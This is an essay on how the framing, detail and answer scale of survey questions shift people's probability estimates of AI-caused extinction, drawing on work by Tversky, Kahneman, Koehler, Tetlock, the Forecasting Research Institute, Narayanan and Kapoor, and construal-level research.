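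Motives have a similar effect. In one problem, 171 students read about Mr P, a businessman with a conviction for smuggling, and ranked the possible conclusions of a police investigation, one of which was that he had killed an employee. When no motive was given, 23% of the students ranked this above the possibility that he was a drug addict. When the motive was "to prevent him from talking to the police", 50% did. Tversky and Kahneman found that a motive raises the judged probability of an act if it explains the act well, seems fairly likely in itself and would not have come to mind unprompted. The writer of a good AI scenario looks for a mechanism with these qualities.

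The test closest to AI forecasting took place in July 1982 at a congress on forecasting in Istanbul. The 115 participants were mostly professional analysts from industry, universities and research institutes, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the probability that, in 1983, the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would completely suspend relations. Participants chose from nine values ranging from less than 0.01% to 50% or more.

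The forecasters who read about Poland gave an average of 0.47%, against 0.14% for those who did not, although adding the invasion could only make the event less likely. These averages are geometric means, which suit widely spread estimates because a few high answers distort them less. The geometric mean of 0.1% and 10% is 1%, while the ordinary mean is about 5%. Two similar comparisons came out the same way, one of them with 245 Canadian students.

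| Event in 1983 | Added cause | Who answered | Event alone | Event with the cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The US and the Soviet Union suspend diplomatic relations | Soviet invasion of Poland | Forecasters | 0.14% | 0.47% |
| US oil consumption falls by 30% | Dramatic rise in oil prices | Forecasters | 0.22% | 0.36% |
| A flood in North America drowns more than 1,000 people | Earthquake in California | Students | 2.2% | 3.1% |

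Naming a cause more than tripled the estimate for Poland but raised the estimate for oil by only about 60%. Tversky and Kahneman suspected that a fall in oil consumption already makes people think of high prices, so mentioning them adds little. The cause in the Poland question was probably less obvious.

They also suggested how the mistake happens. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 4% chance of an invasion and a 10% chance that Washington and Moscow would break off relations if it happened. The probability of both is 0.4%. But it is more natural to imagine the invasion first and then ask how likely the break would be, which gives 10%. The forecaster then has to lower that estimate a lot, and people tend not to lower it enough.

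Tversky and Kahneman think scenarios can stimulate the imagination, show that something is feasible or set limits on a probability, but that they can be "highly misleading" as the main tool for estimating it. Scenarios also favour outcomes that need a sequence of likely steps, such as a plan succeeding, over equally probable outcomes that can come about in many unlikely ways, such as a careful plan failing. A successful AI takeover is therefore easier to narrate than an attempt that fails for one of a hundred small reasons.

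The strength of the fallacy depends on the format of the question. Students estimated what percentage of men in a survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were both over 55 and had had one. In 65% of answers, they gave the smaller group the higher figure. This fell to 31% when students also estimated how many of the men were over 55, to 25% when they estimated a number of men out of 100 instead of a percentage, and to 11% with both changes. People avoid the mistake more easily when they can see that one group is part of another. A survey about AI could ask how many of 1,000 possible futures end in extinction, but people can't count possible futures the way they count men in a sample, so the benefit may not carry over.

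### Support theory

In the conjunction fallacy, details that narrow an event raise people's estimates of its probability. Listing the ways an event could happen can also raise their estimates, even though it doesn't narrow the event. In *Support Theory* (1994), Tversky and the psychologist Derek Koehler explained both effects by proposing that people assign probabilities to descriptions of events rather than to the events themselves, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities.

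The formula appears in Koehler, Brenner and Tversky (1997), in *The Enhancement Effect in Probability Judgment*:

P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

Here A is the possibility in question, B is the alternative, and exactly one of them is true. The support s(A) is how strong the evidence for A seems to the person judging. This support may come from statistics or an impression, such as how easily examples come to mind.

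Suppose someone is estimating the chance that a person who has just died was killed by an accident. If "accident" has a support of 2 and "any other cause" a support of 8, the answer is 2/10, or 20%. If the question is reworded to "a traffic accident, drowning, electrocution or any other accident", the event is the same, but the examples may raise its support to 3, and the answer becomes 3/11, or about 27%. Unpacking the alternative has the opposite effect. If heart disease, cancer and strokes are listed instead, the support for other causes might rise from 8 to 12, and the estimate for accidents would fall to 2/14, or about 14%. None of these estimates is more natural than the others, because each depends on how specifically the question describes the causes.

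The theory includes a rule about how much support each description gets. If H is homicide, and Ha and Hs are homicide by an acquaintance and by a stranger, then

s(H) ≤ s(Ha or Hs) ≤ s(Ha) + s(Hs).

The left half of the rule compares the general description with the list. The right half, from Rottenstreich and Tversky's 1997 work, compares the list with the separate parts. Applied to AI, the rule predicts that a bare question about catastrophe will get the lowest estimate, a question that lists misuse, racing, accidents and loss of control will get a higher one, and the sum of four separate estimates will be the highest. Unpacking can have this effect because a list reminds people of possibilities they had forgotten or draws their attention to ones they already knew.

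Doctors show both effects. Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, gave 59 hospital doctors at Stanford the case of a 22-year-old woman with pain in the lower right of her abdomen. One group divided 100% between gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The other group's list had three more diagnoses, including appendicitis. On average, doctors with the short list put 50% on "none of the above", while those with the long list put a total of 69% on the three added diagnoses and "none of the above". The longer list also lowered the average for gastroenteritis from 31% to 16%. This repeats the fault-tree result with doctors judging the kind of case they see in hospital.

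Forgetting cannot explain what happened with 52 expert physicians in Tel Aviv. They read about a 67-year-old man in hospital after a heart attack, and each physician estimated the chance of one of four outcomes:

- He dies during this stay in hospital (14%).
- He leaves hospital but dies within a year (26%).
- He lives for more than one year but less than ten (55%).
- He lives for more than ten years (69%).

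These outcomes cover every possibility and do not overlap, so the averages should add up to 100%, but they add up to 164%. Every physician knows that a patient might live for five years, yet each seems to have given too much weight to the outcome in the question and too little to the three left out. All four groups also gave higher probabilities than the medical literature supported, so in this case the estimates were inaccurate as well as incoherent.

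Koehler and colleagues offered a formula for this neglect. When a person judges one of four outcomes, the support for the other three is multiplied by a factor w between 0 and 1. If every outcome has a support of 5, each gets a probability of 5 / (5 + w × 15). This is 25% when w = 1, for a total of 100%, and 40% when w = 0.5, for a total of 160%, which is close to the physicians' figure. They also proposed that w falls as the support for the outcome being judged rises, since a person with strong evidence for one answer thinks less about the others.

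This predicts that one piece of evidence can make every possible outcome seem more likely at once, which standard probability theory rules out. Koehler and colleagues tested the prediction on 115 students and staff at Stanford, who estimated the chance that a student was taking each of four social science degrees. Only seven gave estimates that added up to 100% or less. The totals were higher when the student had taken a statistics course, which suits any social scientist, than when the student had taken physics. An essay about how powerful AI is becoming might similarly make misuse, accidents, loss of control and great prosperity all seem more likely.

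The plain question does best when there are only two outcomes. Redelmeier and colleagues gave the heart attack case to 149 medical students in Toronto. Half estimated the chance that the man would survive his hospital stay, and half the chance that he would die during it. The averages were 78% and 21%, which add up to 99%. A plain question about AI extinction also has two outcomes, so the average estimates for them should also add up to about 100%. But Idson, Krantz and colleagues found in *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment* that answers to questions with two outcomes sometimes add up to more than 100% and sometimes to less. The students' answers were also inaccurate, despite being coherent. They put the chance of dying in hospital at 21%, when the Tel Aviv physicians' estimate of 14% was already too high.

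### Tetlock's scenario exercises

People in these experiments read a few lines supplied by a researcher, but the psychologist Philip Tetlock also studied experts who spent time developing scenarios themselves. He spent about 20 years collecting and scoring forecasts by political experts, and reported the results in a 2005 book, *Expert Political Judgment*. He divided the experts into "hedgehogs", who explain events with one big theory, and "foxes", who draw on many ideas and doubt their own conclusions. Foxes usually forecast better.

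Consultants sell scenario exercises to businesses as a remedy for overconfidence. Their clients imagine a wider range of futures than they normally would and write a full story for each, including what would cause it. Tetlock had his experts do this for the possible break-up of Canada and the future of the Japanese economy. In one scenario, Quebec left, the rest of Canada broke apart and Alberta considered closer ties with the United States.

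Before the exercise, the experts' probabilities added up to about 100%. Afterwards every outcome seemed more likely to them, and the average expert's total for Canada was 158%, according to the economist Bryan Caplan in Econlib (2006). The exercise also raised their probabilities for events that never happened, which made the forecasts less accurate. It most affected foxes who specialised in the country in question. Hedgehogs dismissed the stranger stories, so they kept their original estimates.

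LeCompte's review of *Expert Political Judgment* adds that the effect was stronger for stories about change than for stories about things staying the same, and that more detail made it worse. Every story about an AI catastrophe is a story about change. If the same holds for AI, it matters when choosing who should answer questions after reading a scenario, because open-minded specialists are the people whose opinions on AI risk a researcher would most like to have.

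The experts also differed in how they repaired the contradiction once Tetlock pointed it out. Suppose one of them starts with 70% for Canada staying together and 30% for a break-up, and after the exercise says 80% and 78%. A hedgehog would tend to go back to 70% and 30%, while a fox would tend to keep the new proportions by dividing both figures by 1.58, which gives 51% and 49%. The fox's estimates add up to 100% again, so checking their sum would not reveal that the probability of a break-up has risen from 30% to 49% even though nothing has changed in Canada.

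The finding about accuracy is less secure than the finding about totals, since a total of 158% is wrong whatever the outcome. LeCompte calls the evidence on accuracy limited, and it comes from two topics. Canada did stay together, but Quebec's voters rejected independence in 1995 by only about one percentage point, so an expert who had come to think a break-up quite likely was not being foolish.

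### Yudkowsky on extinction

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later criticised estimates made by multiplying stages, applied this psychology to human extinction in *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks* (2008), a chapter in a book on global catastrophes. He retold the Istanbul experiment as a warning to people who forecast the distant future. He also rejected the suggestion that people only appear to commit the conjunction fallacy because they misread the question. One of his reasons was a bet that Tversky and Kahneman had offered to 125 students. They would roll a die with four green faces and two red ones 20 times, and each student would win $25 if their chosen sequence of colours turned up. Most (65%) chose green-red-green-red-red-red over red-green-red-red-red, even though the longer sequence contains the shorter one and so can never win when the shorter one loses.

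Detail can also affect what people will pay for protection. Yudkowsky described a 1993 experiment by Johnson and colleagues with business students who were about to travel to Bangkok. On average, the students would pay $17.19 for terrorism insurance on the flight home, $13.90 for insurance on the flights in both directions and $7.44 for insurance on the whole trip. They offered the most for the least cover, apparently because a single flight is easier to picture. Yudkowsky feared that societies would likewise pay more to prevent one particular country from starting a war with one particular weapon than for a defence that would work against any attacker.

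This supports the plain question, but he also argued that detail can make people feel too safe. Someone might say that a technology is no threat because of safeguards A, B, C, D and E, even though the failure of any one could be fatal. The list sounds reassuring because each safeguard is likely to work, and people tend to overestimate the chance that several likely things will all happen.

People also tend to underestimate the chance that at least one of several unlikely things will happen. If seven independent dangers each have a 10% chance, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.9⁷, or about 52%, which is higher than most people expect. Yudkowsky pointed out that extinction in the next century is this kind of event, because any of several dangers could cause it, including some that nobody has foreseen. By this reasoning, people will overestimate the chance of one vivid story about extinction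 and underestimate the chance of extinction from all causes. A plain question about extinction avoids the vivid story, but people are likely to answer it with too low a figure.

Yudkowsky's warning that people overestimate a series of steps when they judge the whole story by impression is compatible with his later complaint about people who write down a cautious probability for each step and multiply them. He did not test either claim on questions about extinction. He was extending experiments about insurance, dice and bank tellers to a subject on which nobody can check the answers.

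The chapter also gives a reason to distrust base rates. People who live on flood plains tend to treat the worst flood they remember as the worst that could happen, and many refuse flood insurance even at a heavily subsidised price. Nobody has ever experienced human extinction, so people would similarly underestimate its probability. Someone who judges the risk from AI by the fact that no technology has ever wiped out humanity is using a base rate, but may be making the same mistake.

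### When the higher figure may be the better one

The two groups of forecasters in the Istanbul experiment contradicted each other, but the experiment does not show which group was wrong. When they met, Poland was under martial law, and a Soviet invasion was a real possibility. If the forecasters who answered the plain question did not think of Poland, their 0.14% left out one of the likelier ways for relations to end, which the detailed question brought to the other group's attention. Anyone who believed the 0.47% should have raised the plain estimate to at least that level instead of lowering the detailed one.

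Both figures were well below the 2% that the simple rule gives for 1983. The forecasters may have had good reasons to go lower, and the two countries did maintain relations that year. But the short question evidently did not lead professional forecasters to give the base rate. Defenders of plain questions claim an advantage that depends on people looking for a base rate, which a plain question does not prompt them to do.

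Omission can't be the whole explanation. The physicians who assessed the heart attack patient knew about all four outcomes, and no forgotten possibility could justify a total of 164%. Unpacking therefore seems both to remind people of real possibilities and to inflate their estimates for whatever the question names. If an AI survey's estimate rises after researchers add a list of pathways, the increase alone doesn't show how much comes from each effect.

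Unpacking does not always raise an estimate either. In 2004 Sloman and colleagues found that unpacking an event into untypical examples can lower the estimate. This contradicts support theory, under which listing examples should never reduce support. A question about dying of "pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis or any other disease" covers every disease, but it may lead people to think about cirrhosis when they would otherwise have thought about heart disease and cancer. Similarly, a list of pathways to AI catastrophe that starts with the most exotic ones could make catastrophe seem less likely than a bare question would. The evidence that concrete questions bias people upwards therefore applies to typical, plausible details, and many AI scenarios contain details that some readers find plausible and others find absurd.

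Redelmeier and colleagues advised doctors to unpack the alternatives too, and to compare possibilities described at a similar level of detail. They did not conclude that doctors should go back to broad questions. An AI survey that describes four pathways to catastrophe but no ways to avoid it goes against their advice. Suppose a respondent's support for catastrophe is 1 and for no catastrophe is 19, which gives 5%. A list of pathways that doubled the support for catastrophe would raise the answer to 2/21, or 9.5%. If the survey also described how testing, regulation or technical difficulty could prevent a catastrophe, and this raised the support for no catastrophe from 19 to 30, the answer would fall to 2/32, or about 6%.

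## The case that the answer scale makes the number

Mentioning a Soviet invasion of Poland roughly tripled the Istanbul forecasters' estimate of a diplomatic break. The Forecasting Research Institute found a far larger change when it asked a group of graduates about AI-caused extinction in two formats. Their median answer was 2% in one format and 1 in 30 million in the other, a 600,000-fold difference.

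People who hold the third view think that most respondents have no probability of extinction in mind, only a vague feeling such as "possible but very unlikely", and that they look for a number that seems to match it. Most percentages people meet in daily life, such as the chance of rain or of a party winning an election, lie between about 5% and 95%, so 2% looks tiny. Odds remind people of lotteries, where a tiny chance is one in many millions. The same feeling can therefore lead to an answer of 2% when the question asks for a percentage and one in many millions when it asks for odds.

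Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, gave an example in an interview, Rodriguez and Harris's *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (2024). Asked on a New York Times podcast how likely AI was to cause human extinction, Lina Khan, who chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, said that she had to be an optimist, and then put the chance at about 15%, slightly less than the chance of rolling a six with a die.

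### Two per cent or one in 30 million

The institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022. Alongside it, the institute surveyed 912 college graduates, largely from the UK and the US, according to Williams, who summarised the results with the institute. It recruited them through Prolific, a website for online studies, and gave them some of the tournament's questions. The tournament counted a fall in the human population to below 5,000 as extinction.

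When asked for percentages, the graduates gave median estimates between those of the experts and the superforecasters. Karger first wondered whether the institute had learned anything by asking the specialists. The institute then went back to the same graduates with a list of ten events and their probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), a person eventually dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). This time the graduates answered by filling in X in "a 1-in-X chance".

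| Event by 2100 | Experts, % | Superforecasters, % | Graduates, % | Graduates, "1 in X" with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% | 5% | 1 in 15 million |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% | 2% | 1 in 30 million |

If the 2% estimate were right, a person would be 6,000 times as likely to live in a world where AI causes extinction by 2100 as to die from lightning. If the 1 in 30 million estimate were right, death from lightning would be 100 times as likely as extinction from AI. Nobody could sensibly believe both, but AI's share of the total extinction risk hardly changed between the formats, at two fifths in percentages and half in odds. The graduates therefore seem to have had a fairly steady idea of how AI compares with other dangers, but almost no idea how large any of these risks are.

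The survey doesn't show that the odds format caused the drop, because the institute changed the format and added the examples at the same time. The examples could have lowered the answers by themselves. A person who reads that a newborn has a 1 in 10 million chance of becoming president learns what a very small probability looks like, and may also guess that the researchers expect a very small answer. The graduates were also answering for the second time, and some may have taken the new question as a hint that their first answer was wrong.

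A researcher would need four groups of new respondents to separate these causes, with one group each for percentages without examples, percentages with examples, odds without examples and odds with examples. The institute has results only for percentages without examples and odds with examples. In the percentage version of the list, lightning would appear as 0.0003% and the newborn president as 0.00001%. Testing a list of more common events, such as rolling a five (1 in 6) or dying in a car crash (about 1 in 100), would also help show whether odds lower the answers even when nothing on the list is rare.

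The institute took a step in this direction when it cut the rarest events from the list and asked again. Several people then chose the lowest probability available, so the examples do matter to at least some respondents. Karger suggested two possible explanations. These people may be very bad at judging small probabilities, or they may be using the lowest number to say that they think the risk is very low. In the second case, it is a mistake to take their answers literally, and a median calculated from them mostly reflects which events the researcher put on the list.

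Examples can also improve an estimate. During the interview, Karger asked Luisa Rodriguez, the host, how likely an American is to die from a bee or wasp sting, and she guessed less than 1 in a million. After he told her the figure for lightning, she reasoned that deadly allergies to stings were probably somewhat more common than deadly lightning strikes and changed her answer to 1 in 70,000, close to the correct figure of around 1 in 50,000. This is one person and one question, and Karger didn't claim that such examples help on average. The example helped because Rodriguez knew something about how both kinds of death happen, whereas someone comparing lightning with AI catastrophe has much less knowledge to use.

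### The same illnesses in four formats

Researchers can't check the graduates' answers, but they have known since the early 1980s that a change of format can have a similar effect on questions with known answers. Fischhoff and MacGregor (1983), in *Judged Lethality*, asked people how deadly 20 conditions were, from dental problems to cancer. They divided 158 people into four groups and asked each group in a different way. For flu, the questions were roughly these:

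- For every 100,000 people who have flu in a year, how many die of it?
- Last year 80 million people had flu. How many died of it?
- For each person who dies of flu, how many have it and survive?
- In a normal year 5,000 people die of flu. How many have it and survive?

A person who knew how deadly flu is could answer any of them. Fischhoff and MacGregor converted all the answers into deaths per 100,000 cases and took the geometric mean for each group. The table gives rounded figures for four of the conditions.

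| Condition | Deaths per 100,000 cases | Deaths, given the cases | Survivors per death | Survivors, given the deaths | Official statistics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flu | 390 | 6 | 26 | 510 | 6 |
| Diabetes | 490 | 100 | 52 | 5,700 | 800 |
| Heart attack | 13,000 | 3,700 | 130 | 27,000 | 16,000 |
| Cancer | 11,000 | 10,000 | 160 | 22,000 | 38,000 |

With one answer format, people appeared to think diabetes was seven times as deadly as it is, and with another, one-fifteenth as deadly. But the groups ranked the conditions by deadliness in largely the same order, which was close to the official ranking. Like the graduates, they knew the order much better than the amounts.

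Fischhoff and MacGregor could not fully explain the differences. Perhaps people are reluctant to write very large numbers. This fits the group that estimated total survivors, a number that often runs into millions, because their answers were too low. But the group that estimated survivors per death gave an answer for heart attacks that works out at more than 700, when the right answer was about five. Perhaps questions about survivors make people think less about death, but the two survivor formats produced the highest and the lowest death rates.

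In a second experiment, people were told the right answers for ten conditions and, about an hour later, unexpectedly asked to recall them. The group that estimated survivors per death had typically been wrong by a factor of about ten, by far the worst of the four groups. After learning the answers, it was wrong by a factor of 2.6, about the same as the others. People can evidently learn figures presented in a format even when they are bad at estimating in it.

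There are two possible explanations for these results. People may have one underlying belief about how deadly diabetes is, which they translate into numbers well or badly depending on the format. If so, a good enough format would reveal that belief. Or they may know separate, loosely connected things about deaths, cases and survivors, and answer from whichever the question brings up. The difference matters for AI because, if the second explanation is right, someone who says 2% and later 1 in 30 million has no single underlying estimate for a better format to reveal. Fischhoff and MacGregor thought it was probably impossible to settle which explanation is right for knowledge people pick up in ordinary life.

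### The dispute over answer lists

Some surveys offer a list of probabilities instead of an empty box, but the researcher then has to decide which ones to include. One survey on existential catastrophe from AI offered 33 options, from 0.0001% to 100%. Fourteen were below 10%, and only two, 95% and 100%, were above 90%. A critic whose own survey had let respondents write in a number objected that this list made low answers look normal. The low options also came first, and the critic had to scroll down three pages to reach 65%, but doubted that the order mattered much.

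The list's designer could reply that low probabilities need more options. Going from 1% to 2% doubles the risk, just as going from 40% to 80% does, and someone who thinks the risk is 0.01% needs to be able to say so. Measured by ratios, the list is sparse at the bottom, with one option for each factor of ten between 0.0001% and 0.1%. A graduate who thought the risk was 1 in 30 million would have to choose an option 30 times too high. The critic is right about the top, though. A respondent who is 99% sure of catastrophe must choose between 95% and certainty, while one who is 99% sure there will be no catastrophe can tick 1%. Any list has this problem to some extent, because its designer has to guess where the answers will fall, and respondents may take the guess as information.

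A distorting scale matters less when a researcher only wants to compare two questions. Both groups at the Istanbul congress chose from the same nine values, so the scale can't explain why the forecasters who read about Poland gave the higher answer, though it may well have affected the size of both answers.

### "Feelings dressed up as numbers"

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, object to extinction probabilities in any format. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways, and that none of them works for AI.

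Forecasters can extrapolate from past cases, as insurers do with car accidents. Insurers' estimates might differ by something like 20% depending on which drivers they compare. For AI, people have extrapolated from the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor think we can learn nothing from these cases about whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

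A forecaster can also calculate the risk from a theory. This works for asteroids because astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can work out from them how often large ones happen. Data from nuclear tests help show how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin agriculture. There is no comparable theory of technological progress or how governments will behave.

That leaves personal judgment, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". The middle half of the AI experts in the tournament gave estimates from 0.25% to 12%, and three quarters of the superforecasters gave estimates of 1% or less. Narayanan and Kapoor read the participants' explanations and found the kind of speculation anyone might offer, such as the idea that AI might cool the planet because computers run better in the cold.

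Forecasters often say that people should trust them because of their record. Narayanan and Kapoor reply with a thought experiment about two forecasters who answer different sets of questions, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0% to 100%. One always gives the correct probability. The other does too, except that she never goes below 1%. Each would have to answer about a hundred million questions for the better forecaster to have a 95% chance of getting the better score.

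It takes about a hundred million questions to tell the two forecasters apart by their scores, because they differ on only one question in 100, and then by less than a percentage point. Under a common logarithmic scoring rule, the better forecaster has an advantage on the order of 0.0001 per question, while luck moves the score on a single question by about 0.3. Averaging over many questions reduces the effect of luck in proportion to the square root of their number. After a hundred million questions, it is about 0.00003, small enough for the advantage to show. With squared-error scoring, it takes about a trillion questions.

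This is a strong argument against relying on ordinary track records, but it doesn't show that such a bias is undetectable. Ordinary track records are a weak test because nearly all the questions are about fairly likely events. A forecaster might instead give 1% to each of 300 unrelated events whose real chance is one in a million. If her 1% were right, about three of them should happen, and the chance of none happening would be only 5%. A few hundred well-chosen questions could therefore expose an error this large. They could not show whether a forecaster who does well on rare accidents also does well on AI, so the lack of similar past cases remains a problem.

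Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that scoring rules push estimates up. The logarithmic rule gives an infinite penalty to anyone who says 0% to something that then happens, so it is safer to err on the high side. A forecaster who can't decide between 1%, 0.01% and 0.0001% gets the best expected score by reporting the average, about 0.34%, rather than the middle value, 0.01%. They think the middle value might be closer to what people mean by a belief. But the average is the right number for a decision, because if each of the three is equally likely to be correct, the chance of the event is 0.34%. It is less clear that people who report 1% or 2% have done this averaging.

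These differences matter to governments that weigh costs against benefits. With 8 billion people alive, a 2% chance of extinction amounts to 160 million expected deaths, and a 1 in 30 million chance to about 270. Narayanan and Kapoor fear that a government might restrict AI development, greatly harming some companies and users, because of an estimate it could not justify to them. They want policies that would help even if the risk were negligible. One reader objected below the essay that uncertainty also means the risk could be high, and that the policies should help in that case too.

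### What rough numbers are for

Karger, who gave Narayanan and Kapoor feedback on a draft, agrees that the tournament's figures may be far from the truth. He defends collecting them because people who argue about AI policy already rely on unstated estimates. A member of Congress who holds a hearing on extinction has presumably decided that the risk is large enough to matter. Publishing the experts' 3% and the superforecasters' 0.38% lets anyone explain why they are more worried than one group or less worried than the other. Karger compares collecting these forecasts with surveying people about expected inflation, which economists have done since the 1960s.

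He also suggests that a policymaker with conflicting figures work through a decision once with 0.3% and once with 3%, and trust the result more if it comes out the same. He gave the example of a report by the economist Matt Clancy on whether science does more good than harm, where the results depended heavily on which group's forecasts Clancy used. Molly Hickman of the forecasting website Metaculus likewise argued, in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (Hickman, 2024), that probabilities for such events can be useful for policy. However, *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) recommends that policymakers use other tools for uncertainty instead of always asking experts for a probability.

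Karger's check works well when estimates differ by a factor of ten, but few decisions would be the same at 2% and at 1 in 30 million. His defence therefore depends on experts being much less sensitive to the format than the public, and there is little evidence for this. Superforecasters use probabilities all the time, and their median of 0.38% shows that they did not feel bound to whole percentages. Many of the experts had settled views before they joined. One member of the institute's staff, speaking personally, expected both groups to be less affected for these reasons. But even if the effect on the experts were a thousand times smaller than on the graduates, it would still reduce the experts' estimate from 3% to 1 in 20,000.

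The tournament results hint that personal habits with numbers may affect people's estimates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that people who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for nuclear weapons and biological threats, as one would expect if some people write larger numbers than others when they mean "unlikely". Karger instead favors the explanation that people differ in how fragile they think the world is, though he accepts that some may just be too gloomy or too cheerful. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that experts and superforecasters performed about equally well on short-run questions, so those results don't help to choose between the two groups' extinction estimates.

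Morris (2023) explained in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* that people usually treat a tiny probability as zero, but treat it as much larger than it is once someone asks them to think about it. To study the problem directly, the institute planned to check whether good forecasters contradict themselves about tiny probabilities, test them in simulated worlds where the researchers know the right answer, and ask them whether a risk is higher or lower than, say, that of being struck by lightning. Morris noted that if forecasters can't tell 0.000001% from 0.001%, some supporters of precaution would conclude that society should treat the lower figure as if it were the higher one.

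By September 2024 Pavel Atanasov, who works with the institute, was leading a large experiment on questions with known answers. Karger said some ways of asking were producing more accurate estimates of low probabilities than others, but the team had answers from only a few hundred people and he did not know whether the result would hold. The institute had not yet tried the "1 in X" question on experts or superforecasters. Karger hoped to have better answers in a year or two. The institute does not appear to have published any results from this work, so it is still unknown whether a different format would change the experts' 3% estimate.

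## Does abstract thinking lower probability estimates?

The graduates whose median went from 2% to 1 in 30 million were judging the same event both times. Estimates of the same event might also change with how abstractly the respondent is thinking. According to construal level theory, developed by the psychologists Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman, people can think about anything at a high level, in terms of its gist and purpose, or at a low level, in terms of its particulars. If high-level thinking makes events seem less likely, a question about AI catastrophe that gives no details may get a low answer because it is abstract, even from someone who has every route to catastrophe in mind.

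### From distance to abstraction to improbability

Construal-level theory was at first about time. Trope and Liberman, in *Temporal Construal* (2003), proposed that the further in the future an event is, the more people think of it in terms of a few essential features. Someone moving house next year thinks of a fresh start, but the day before the move they think about boxes and where to park the van. *Construal-level theory of psychological distance* (2010) covers four kinds of distance from oneself here and now: in time, in space, between people, and between what is real and what is only possible.

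*Seeing the Forest When Entry Is Unlikely* (Wakslak, Trope and colleagues, 2006) suggests that distance might lead to abstraction because people know fewer details about distant things than about what they are experiencing. They may then keep thinking abstractly about distant things even when they know them well. Abstract descriptions also stay applicable for longer. *What are the Odds?* (Vrablicz, 2021), a master's thesis at the University of Vienna, gives the example of an invitation to watch a film, which makes sense in many more times and places than an invitation to watch Netflix.

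The theory also predicts that thinking about something abstractly makes it feel further away, because people associate abstract thought with distance. *The effect of level of construal on the temporal distance of activity* (Liberman, Trope and colleagues, 2007) reported four studies of this. People who thought about why someone would do an activity, instead of how, considered a later date more suitable for it.

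The link to probability is the claim that unlikelihood is a kind of distance. Wakslak, Trope and colleagues reasoned that an event that may never happen lies outside a person's experience, just as an event on another continent does. They pointed out that English speakers call an unlikely event a "remote possibility".

Wakslak (2012), in *The where and when of likely and unlikely events*, tested whether people associate unlikely things with distant places. She told 28 students on the American East Coast that 85% of cats have one protein in their blood and 15% have another. The students then had to decide which of two cats had the rare protein and which had the common one. One cat belonged to a friend 3 miles away and the other to a friend 3,000 miles away. Nothing in the story linked the protein to the place, but 20 of the 28 students gave the rare protein to the distant cat. The sample was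 small, and because the students had to choose, a slight leaning could have produced a clear majority.

If abstract thinking makes things feel distant, and unlikely things count as distant, then abstract thinking should make events seem unlikely.

### The prediction for AI catastrophe

A question about whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100 is distant in nearly every sense used in the theory. The date is more than 70 years off, the victims are mostly strangers, and nothing like it has ever happened. The wording is also abstract, because "AI" and "extinction" are broad categories and the question mentions no particular people or places. A respondent should therefore think about it at a high level, feel that it is distant, and give a low probability. A scenario that specifies a company, a laboratory and a month should feel closer and get a higher estimate.

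The conjunction fallacy and support theory already predict much of this. Construal level theory differs in predicting that an estimate can change even if the researcher keeps the wording, the list of pathways and the answer scale the same. For example, someone who has just answered ten questions about the purpose of technology should give a lower estimate of AI catastrophe than someone who has just described how to install a printer.

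### Hanson's near and far thinking

The economist Robin Hanson drew a different lesson from the same theory. Since 2008 he has written on his blog, Overcoming Bias, about "near" and "far" thinking, his names for the low and high levels. He argued that because distance, abstraction and improbability bring each other to mind, people imagine the far future with all of these qualities. They expect large global events that follow a simple theory or trend, picture other people as a uniform block, and neglect practical details. This makes them too confident about the future and too interested in unlikely, dramatic events. He thought people were especially ready to see history as heading towards a conflict with a united enemy that opposes their deepest values.

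A story about AI systems taking over the world fits that description very well. Hanson's reading therefore implies that abstract thinking about the far future could make people take an AI catastrophe too seriously, while the simple version of the theory implies that abstract thinking lowers their estimates. Wakslak's cat experiment gives Hanson some support. If people feel that unlikely events belong in distant places and times, then moving the date from 2030 to 2100 could make an extraordinary event seem more fitting, even apart from the extra years in which it could happen. So the abstract wording of a question about 2100 should lower the estimate, while the distant date might raise it, and the theory doesn't specify how strong either effect is.

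Hanson also suggested that people use far thinking largely to make a good impression, and near thinking to make decisions. On this view, an answer about 2100 may show what a respondent cares about more than what they expect. He inferred his account of the future from other people's experiments, so it depends on whether those experiments hold up.

### The experiments on probability

In *The Effect of Construal Level on Subjective Probability Estimates* (2009), Cheryl Wakslak and Trope prompted people to think abstractly or concretely, then asked them to judge probabilities. One way to prompt this is to have people write about an everyday activity, such as opening a bank account. Some write about why they would do it, which directs attention to purposes, and others write about how, which directs attention to the steps. Wakslak and Trope used several such methods and several kinds of probability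 judgment, and found that people prompted to think abstractly gave lower probabilities.

The effect appeared even when the exercise was unrelated to the events people were judging. This is the strongest part of the evidence because it rules out the explanations from fault trees and support theory. An exercise about a bank account does not remind people of a forgotten cause of an unrelated event or add plausible details to it.

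Even if the effect is real, concrete thinking may not give more accurate estimates. If abstract thinking lowers estimates of whatever outcome a question names, it should lower estimates of good outcomes too. Suppose one group would normally put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 5%, and another would put the chance of no extinction at 95%. If abstract thinking cut both estimates by a fifth, they would fall to 4% and 76%, which add up to only 80%. The same effect would make the first group seem less worried about AI and the second more worried. The experiments therefore test how stable estimates are, and showing which way of thinking is better calibrated would take a separate argument.

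The effect might also be small compared with others in this field. If a concrete frame of mind multiplied a person's odds by 1.5, an estimate of 5% would become about 7%. That difference would matter in a careful survey, but it is far smaller than the change in the graduates' answers.

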